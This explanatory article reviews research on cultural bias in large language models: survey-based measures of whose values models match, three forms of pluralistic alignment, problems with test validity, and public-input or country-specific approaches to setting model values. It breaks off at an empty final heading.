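# Cultural insensitivity and value pluralism in large language models

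## What cultural insensitivity is and what pluralism asks of a model

Cultural insensitivity in a large language model is a failure to take account of the norms, conventions or values of the people it answers. A large language model ("model" for short) is a system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request, or prompt. Companies deploy the same model across many countries, and a reply that suits a user in one country can puzzle or offend a user in another. In June 2023, researchers at ByteDance asked ChatGPT for its best joke in both English and Chinese. The English reply was a pun about atoms that worked. The Chinese reply was a harmless riddle about a gorilla and a banana, but its punchline made sense only in English, where "orangutan" sounds like "orange".

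The exchange comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues' *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), a survey of what developers should check before anyone relies on a model. Its seven categories are reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norm, and robustness, and they contain 29 sub-categories. "Cultural insensitivity" is listed under "Social Norm", along with toxicity (rude, threatening or identity-attacking language) and unawareness of emotions (replies that ignore a user's distress). The joke appears under fairness, as an example of uneven quality between languages, so the two categories are hard to separate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), a summary for a catalogue of AI risk frameworks, repeats the same categories.

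In their two-paragraph entry on cultural insensitivity, Liu and colleagues write that regions differ in politics, religion and culture, that regulation may enforce some of those differences, and that users in different places may react differently to the same comment or piece of news. They advise collecting good data locally, from local users. As evidence of bias, they cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which a model did markedly better when the prompt set an American context, and two studies of the values and "personality" of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The remedies they cite are mostly general training methods: learning from human feedback, self-correction against a written list of principles, and training in a simulated society. Only Solaiman and Dennison's method, which further trains a model on examples chosen to express target values, is aimed specifically at cultural values.

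Liu and colleagues then tested several models on eight sub-categories, which did not include cultural insensitivity. They chose topics that others had studied less and that were easier to test. For safety, they counted how often a model refused unsafe requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. That design works when one response is right for everyone. Whether a reply offends depends on who reads it, so a comparable test of cultural insensitivity would need local readers.

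The survey also makes recommendations that can conflict. It describes the Social Norm category as "reflecting the universally shared human values" and limits it to values that most people would agree do society good. On contested matters, such as abortion, immigration or monarchy, it says models should stay neutral. Yet it also rejects one-size-fits-all solutions and calls for "local alignments", meaning training designed for a particular culture, norm or law. Norms that vary between countries are not universally shared. The neutral answer can also differ from the locally fitting one, since monarchy is open to debate in some countries while the law limits speech about it in others. The survey gives no rule for choosing between the two answers.

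### Three failures behind the same bad answer

A cultural norm is a shared expectation in a community about how to behave in a given situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives the example that laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. People rarely write such rules down. A value, such as obedience or personal freedom, is a broader view about what is good, right or important. Two communities can both value generosity but have different norms for showing it. *We Politely Insist* (2025) collects examples from taarof, the Persian code of politeness. A shopkeeper may insist that a customer need not pay, and a host may offer food several times because a first refusal counts as good manners. A model that took the shopkeeper's words literally might advise a visitor to say thank you and leave without paying,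 even though the customer is expected to pay.

An answer like that can have several causes. The simplest is that the model does not know the norm, where "know" means only that it gives the right answer to a direct question. An earlier study found models' estimates of everyday American norms more accurate than those of most human participants. But models do not capture differences between societies as well, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) also reports wide gaps in models' factual and practical knowledge. It describes results on NormAd, a set of about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries, each built around a local norm. Models judged stories that kept to the norm more accurately than stories that broke it. A tendency to agree would produce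 the same pattern, so some of the correct answers may not reflect knowledge of the norm.

A model can also know a convention and fail to apply it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this with units of measurement, because most countries have one standard answer. It uses 4,992 conversations, each tied to a picture, in which a user from one of ten countries asks for a quantity such as a temperature or a price. The user also gives hints about their country, such as a purchase at Fnac.com or a phone number in the French format. With one hint the models named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two hints almost always. Their choice of unit was much less accurate. With no hints it was right 30 to 60 per cent of the time, since a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture, and it improved slowly as hints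 were added. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country.

The models therefore had the knowledge but did not use it. *The Culture Within* (2026) makes the same distinction about a model's internal workings, where a model may encode a norm without relying on it. Miao and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models, and the larger ones came closer to closing the gap when given the step-by-step instruction, so the strongest current models may do better. On the other hand, nobody disputes what a French oven dial shows, and most norms are less clear. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health questions from invented users who revealed their norms only indirectly. The models did well when a user seemed to avoid a local norm but rarely followed cues that a user kept to one. Because the models left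 the norm out by default, their success with users who avoided it is weak evidence of adaptation.

A model can also treat one culture's answer as everybody's. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions in 12 languages about things that vary from place to place, such as laws, dates and measurements, without naming a place. The answers leaned towards the United States even when the question was in a language other than English. But a model's defaults need not all match the same country. Without any hints, the models that Miao and colleagues tested most often guessed that a user was American, when they guessed at all, yet they preferred metric units.

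Counting broken norms doesn't show why a model broke them. In *Cultural Compass* (2026), three leading models of the time all violated norms from NormAd, but less often for countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden than for China or South Korea. Either missing knowledge or an American or European default could explain this gap. More local data helps a model that hasn't learned a norm, but may do little for one that has learned it and doesn't use it.

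### How a default gets into a model

Psychologists call the populations closest to this default WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), and these are the people psychology has mostly studied. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) apply the term to models, citing survey-based work in which the models' answers skewed American, liberal and wealthy.

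Such a skew can enter at any stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with answers that people wrote. In training on human preferences, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

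Different people shape each stage, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Web users supply the text, many of them without knowing it. Developers decide which text passes the quality filters. Annotators rank the answers, often after a manager or client has decided which values should take priority. Mor-Lan and colleagues found the American default stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, than in the base versions of those models, so the web alone does not explain it.

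Preference training has another problem that a more diverse pool of annotators would not fix. It fits the model to an average preference and so, Sorensen and colleagues argue, treats disagreement between people as noise. They compared several models' answers, before and after such training, with those of survey respondents, using a distance that is zero when two sets of answers have identical proportions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. They present the results only as initial support for a hypothesis, but the figures suggest that the usual training can move a model's answers away from those of both Americans and Japanese.

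### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with different values, without averaging those values into one view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model gives every reasonable answer to a question and no others. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

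*Steerable pluralism* requires the model to give answers consistent with a stated perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value.

*Distributional pluralism* concerns frequencies. The model should give each answer as often as a stated population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

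The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give that answer.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets. Suppose that some residents want broad expansion, some want expansion with exemptions, and others want to keep current access. An Overton answer covers all three positions. For a steerable answer, the user sets a priority, such as access for people with limited mobility, and the model explains and follows it coherently. For the distributional test, suppose that 50 per cent of residents favour broad expansion, 30 per cent favour expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent favour current access. The model passes if its answers, over many repetitions, fall in about those proportions.

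A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Someone who asks the distributional model once gets one opinion, and one time in five it is that nothing should change. The Overton model gives everybody the same three-part answer, which may present a minority view as equal to a majority one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance and suggest that answers could include how much support each view has. A model that follows the mobility condition perfectly may still recommend broad expansion to every user who sets no condition. A model can also match the frequencies of people's answers closely and still leave out a view. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose each of three answers, and the model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. Only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, but the model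 never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

The best form of pluralism depends on the use. Sorensen and colleagues see Overton pluralism as suited to advice, steerable pluralism to customisation, and distributional pluralism to simulating a population, for instance to pilot a survey. Distributional pluralism would suit customer support poorly, because the system's answers would vary in proportion to public opinion.

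Each of the three kinds of pluralism means little until someone names a reference population, the people whose judgments define success. Distributional pluralism obviously needs one, since the model's shares of answers have to match the shares in some population. Overton pluralism needs one because people may disagree about which answers are reasonable, as shopkeepers on the affected streets and commuters from the suburbs might. The need is easier to overlook with steerable pluralism. A model told to answer as a person with limited mobility will change its answer, but only evidence from such people can show whether the new answer reflects their views or a stereotype. When a model is steered toward a principle instead of a group, the test needs people qualified to judge whether the answer follows that principle.

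Whether a model passes can also depend on the choice of population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three forms say too little about how values are "socially organized, contested, and enacted". In the car-free case, a list of positions with percentages leaves out that a planner, a shopkeeper and a wheelchair user have different relationships to the street and different power over what happens to it. The objection is fair, but the paper's alternative, which draws on the sociologists Mead and Bourdieu, has not yet been tested in practice.

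A model that learns a country's dominant norm may serve most users there better but still leave out the views of everyone there who disagrees, so cultural alignment does not guarantee pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that stated both a form of pluralism and a human reference that their method could classify. Ten of the 29 tested whether a model matches the distribution of answers in particular countries or regions, but none tested whether a model can set out the range of reasonable views within a country or region.

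## Measuring whose values and norms a model follows

### From survey answers to a distance

Most researchers who measure a model's values use a survey that people have already answered. The usual choice is the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey whose seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022. The researcher picks some of its questions and a reference population, such as adults in Nigeria, then gives the model one question at a time with its answer options and tells it to reply with only an option. Because replies can vary from run to run, the researcher asks each question many times and compares the share of replies that chose each option with the share of people in the reference population who chose it.

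One way to compare them is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the model's share for answer y, and Q(y) is the population's share. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and a distance of 1 means the model never gives an answer that anyone in the population gave.

The distance depends on how the researcher groups people. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 0.8 of one group and 0.2 of an equally large group choose option A, and a model swaps the two shares. For each group, the model's shares for options A and B are both off by 0.6, so the distance is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. For the whole population, the errors cancel and the distance is 0. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed.

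Total variation also ignores the order of the options. On a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", an answer that moves from 1 to 2 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 10. Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers move. Others compare averages, which lose more information. A country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 10 has the same average as a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares three scoring methods, some of which use averages and some of which use the share of answers each option gets. The studies below use different measures, so their scores are not comparable.

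### Whose answers the models' answers resemble

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put World Values Survey questions to GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation was, the less its average answers resembled GPT's (r = −.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). On some dimensions, GPT's answers were unlike those of any nation, including the ones closest to it overall.

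The pattern appeared in how GPT grouped things as well as in the opinions it expressed. In one psychological task, people say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and a beard, belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

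Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models the ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a well-known map of cultural values. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers told the models to answer as "an average human being", or a near-synonym, and averaged the results over ten wordings, except for the oldest model, GPT-3, which got only one. All five were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

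National income may describe this pattern better than "Western" does. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, scored 64 countries and territories separately on each letter of WEIRD and compared their answers to 47 questions with those of GPT-3.5 Instruct. With the other factors held constant, national income was the best predictor of a close match (a standardised coefficient of −0.47, against −0.32 for being Western), and education, industry and democracy had no detectable effect. A cluster containing Russia and the major East Asian countries matched about as well as the cluster containing the United States, but the clusters come from answers the model gave when told which country to answer for. Qi and colleagues also tested only one, older model, because GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused more questions. Still, Atari and colleagues similarly found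 that GPT's resemblance to a nation rose with the nation's income per head (r = .85).

Almost all of this evidence concerns American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. It used a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. It ran each survey 20 times in every condition and standardised the ratings so that a tendency to rate everything high or low would not affect the comparison. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean towards American answers was about ten times as large as the effect of a model's Chinese origin. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

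Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the Chinese respondents. On the moral questionnaire, even the average of the Chinese answers was slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the gap was much larger for each of the twenty models than for that average. The result does not contradict Qi and colleagues, since a model can match China better than it matches most countries and still match the United States better.

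### A model's own answers and its estimates of other people's

A model that answers like an American by default might still predict accurately how Jordanians would answer. Tao and colleagues' second experiment used country prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, people of a named country. When the prompt described an average person born and living in Jordan, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. With the same prompt for Finland, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o estimated Finnish answers poorly even though its default answers were almost the same as the Finnish ones.

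Country prompting cut GPT-4o's average distance across all countries from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71 per cent of countries and GPT-4 Turbo closer to 81 per cent. GPT-4o did worse for some places, including Taiwan and Switzerland.

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) examines only models' estimates of people's moral values, comparing predictions for 48 nations with the answers of 90,802 people. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) explains that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google predicted how the average person in each country would rate statements about six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as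 the United States and Australia cared about morality overall, and underestimated how much people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia did. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Zewail and colleagues then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, built on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern. The main survey was online, so its respondents may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than other people in their countries.

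These errors matter most to researchers who want to use models in place of survey respondents. They also limit country prompting, because a model that misjudges what Moroccans value cannot answer well as a Moroccan.

### Testing conduct in conversation

Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. *Cultural Compass* examines free-form replies instead. It separates norms between people, which a model's advice should take into account, from norms for how the model should treat the user. In Egypt, for example, a guest who leaves a little food on the plate shows appreciation for the host's hospitality. A model breaks this norm if it advises a visitor to finish everything out of politeness.

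Each norm gets 40 prompts, which combine four kinds of request with five situations, each written with and without the country's name. In some situations the user challenges the norm, and in one, used as a control, the norm is irrelevant. After the model replies, one judge model picks the relevant norms from a list, and another decides whether the reply violates them. A reply that corrects a user who is breaking a norm does not count as a violation.

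When the prompt named no country, the violation rate for norms between people was 0.22 for Gemini 2 Flash, 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt named the country, Gemini's rate fell to 0.16, GPT-4o's stayed the same and Claude's rose to 0.07. These rates do not show how often real users see a violation, because some of the prompts invite one. Each prompt also got only one reply, and no human experts checked the judges' decisions. When a prompt names no country and the model has no other sign that the user is in Egypt, it can hardly be faulted for missing an Egyptian norm.

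*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree course that one's parents chose and paid for. Two other models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted each country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same range, from the ratings. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85 points). For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

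However, a rating of advice and a rescaled survey average have no common unit, so the size of these gaps means little. Some pairings are also loose, such as the use of attitudes to divorce to represent attitudes to arranged marriage. The differences between topics are easier to interpret. The models favoured personal choice in dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but tended to advise caution when a user wanted to challenge a manager.

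### How much depends on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey tests of cultural alignment rest on three assumptions, and they tested each one on five leading models of the time.

*Stability* means that a model's answers stay much the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries, a measure of how far their answers typically spread, was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

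In a second stability test, the models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models' preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale, the role in the prompt (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and whether they had to give reasons first. Asking for reasons caused the largest shift. This shift is less damaging than the effect of option order, since people may also judge differently when they have to explain themselves.

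*Extrapolability* means that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models answer a survey for 65 countries. The survey measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions and then by smaller sets. Groupings based on only a few dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem is with short surveys and not with models in particular. Each model also answered for only 13 countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries.

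A model is *steerable* if a prompt can make it answer as people of a given culture do. Khan and colleagues measured the average distance between the models' answers and those of the 15 countries, and divided it by the average distance between one country and another. A ratio near 1 would mean that the models' answers were about as close to a country's answers as another country's were. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using half of the questions and their human answers. With either prompt, another country's answers were on average a better guide to a country's answers than a model's were. Part of the gap may arise because a country's score averages many people's answers and so tends to be moderate, while a model that picks one option per question gives more extreme scores, as any single citizen would.

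Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o preferred some countries to others when it had to choose between saving lives in two of them, but when Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. The forced choice may have created the ranking, or the neutral option may hide a weak preference, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was also enough to change models' answers to moral dilemmas.

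Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited, that the three assumptions may hold in some circumstances, and that their results do not make such tests fundamentally invalid.

### Which findings hold up

This criticism applies most strongly to exact positions on a cultural map. Tao and colleagues varied how the prompt described the respondent, but not its tone. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test on twelve models with neutral, friendly and combative prompts. Changing the tone moved one small model by 2.4 map units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study, though another model hardly moved. The criticism also applies to the reported gains from country prompting, since GPT-4o's average gain was only 0.85 units and was measured with ten questions.

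The general direction of the bias looks more reliable. Two of Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half when the prompt was neutral. Nguyen and Ahmad also compared how much each model's answers varied across repeated runs and different wordings with how much answers varied between models. The variation within a model was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. But that can happen because the models answer alike, so it weakens the case for ranking the models but not the evidence for a shared bias.

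A format effect can't easily explain Haslett and colleagues' result either. Their models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims as less justifiable. A tendency to pick high numbers would have pushed all four ratings in the same direction. Zewail and colleagues' use of two questionnaires and several languages also partly protects their result from format effects. The finding about wealth is weaker because the detailed analysis comes from one model. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers per question, but this doesn't rule out a format effect, because repeating one format doesn't show how answers would change in another.

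### What a sound test needs

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design in advance, which stops them from choosing the format with the most striking result, and that they try to disprove their own findings. This means varying the order and labels of the options, the wording and the tone, and running the test with and without a neutral option. Researchers can then compare how much the model's answers vary across formats with how much answers vary between countries. If the two are about equal, the test cannot show which country the model resembles.

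Results should also include refusals. Haslett and colleagues had to leave five models out of their main World Values Survey comparison because those models always refused certain questions, such as the one on abortion. Chinese and American respondents differ on abortion, so excluding such models can distort a comparison between the two countries.

The questions should cover several areas of life, with some held back to check whether a match on one topic extends to another. Scores for groups within a country would expose the error in Wu and Bodhwani's example, but only if each group has enough respondents for a reliable estimate. It also helps to know how well one half of a country's respondents predicts the other half, because no model should be expected to do better than that.

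A model that gives stable survey answers may still behave differently when someone asks it for advice, so a sound test includes ordinary conversations. People from the community in question should judge at least a sample of the replies. *Cultural Compass* and Jeripity Venkata's study both used models as judges, and Jeripity Venkata notes that such judges may share the bias they are meant to detect.

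## Deciding whose values should count

Developers who know which values a model favors must still decide which ones it should favor. They can ask members of the public, adapt the model to each country, or set limits that no local preference can override. Companies already combine these approaches, although different approaches can lead to opposite answers to the same request.

### Asking the public

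The case for asking the public is that people who disagree about what a model should do may still accept the result of a process that gave each of them an equal say. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) take this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel and apply it to a working model. The team came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

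The result was a collective constitution, a list of principles drawn from the public's statements and votes. Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, already used such lists. A model compares pairs of answers against a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training favours the answer that fits the principle better. Whoever writes the principles therefore directly influences how the model behaves.

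A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not match by race. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, insults and requests that a constitution cannot meet, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

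To choose among the 275, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. They then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and ∏ means the probabilities for all groups are multiplied together. If 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 70 per cent support in each group scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and ranks higher, even though its average support is lower (70 per cent against 72.5, if the groups are the same size).

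The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so neither statement in the example would have passed. A statement needed just over 85 per cent support in both groups, or more in one to make up for less in the other. Many statements met this standard because participants mostly agreed, and the median score was 0.70.

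*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is not quite right, since a statement needed far more than a bare majority, and either group could block it if more than about 28 per cent of its members failed to agree. The objection is stronger for small minorities. A religious minority that makes up 3 per cent of the sample and votes like everyone else on most statements will not form its own group, so it cannot block the few statements on which it differs. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With 90 per cent support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

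Selecting for consensus also leaves out whatever the two groups disagreed about. Compared with Anthropic's list, the public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Such principles give little guidance when communities want different things, and people who all want a respectful answer may disagree about what respect requires. Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles, so they left the trade-offs to the model.

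They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model used the public's list, and the standard model used the list that Anthropic used for Claude. The two scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a stereotype test, including age, disability and nationality. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

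On a test based on US opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. What people want from a model can therefore differ from their own opinions, and a comparison with survey answers would count this model as failing even where it did what the public wanted. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

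### What a thousand people can say about the world

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged a model's responses instead of proposing principles. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave.

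Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. However, OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore result from that training rather than from the Spec.

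OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a reasoning model, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, OpenAI accepted a change allowing political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI notes that participants judged single responses without weighing wider effects, such as mass political persuasion or risks to children. That is a fair reason for caution, but the company still made the final decision on the subjects where the public disagreed with it most. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

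A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of a population that holds a view to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population is. Huang and colleagues' sample comes fairly close to this for American adults who have heard of generative AI. OpenAI's sample does not do so for the world. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, and each participant saw only some of the prompts. Participants also had to read English, so those from countries such as Japan or Mexico were probably unusual in other ways. A handful of people is enough to raise objections that the company's staff had missed, but a survey like this cannot show what most people in the world want.

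Public input has had some influence on the Model Spec, the document that governs OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, that led directly to some changes, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the company's channels for public feedback. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority, so the public has less influence over the firmest rules than over the details. Anthropic used the public constitution to train an experimental model, while the Claude models of the time used the company's own list. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on principles chosen by public vote, but not that public votes shape the constitution Anthropic uses now.

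### Adapting to each country

Both exercises aimed for a single set of defaults for everyone. Liu and colleagues' call for local data suggests different defaults for different places, which governments also want. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that few countries can build a leading model themselves, so many ask for a version of an existing one that fits their language, laws and culture. Its example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

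OpenAI lets a local version change the language, accent and tone, and comply with local law. No version may enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and nobody may use one to manipulate people on a large scale or to reduce their participation in civic life. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that users will keep easy access to information that is critical to their safety, and that localisation will not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires the model to leave something out, OpenAI promises for these products to tell users in the response what kind of information is missing and why.

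These rules are clear about facts but less clear about advice. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemma about the degree course that the parents chose, a model could tell a student in one country to put her family first and a student in another to put her own wishes first, while giving both the same facts. The two answers would differ in more than tone, yet a promise to reflect local "norms and values" seems to encourage such differences.

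A planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates is a harder case for the rules than the Estonian one. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI is working on it with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. The version is for the government's own use, should be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and may restrict some content. One person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hopes the chatbot will present a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would further train an existing model instead of building a new one. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the country, and users would see a notice when the law blocks an answer.

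If the government's version followed the monarchy's line, it could conflict with OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts. But that promise covers products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a version made with G42 for officials. A notice about missing content would not reveal a slant, because a model's answers can favour a government through emphasis alone.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to accommodate Abu Dhabi. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. In November 2026 the emirate signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) adds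 that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These ties give the government bargaining power that ordinary Emirati users lack, though they don't show that OpenAI has made exceptions to its rules for money.

### Limits that no local preference can override

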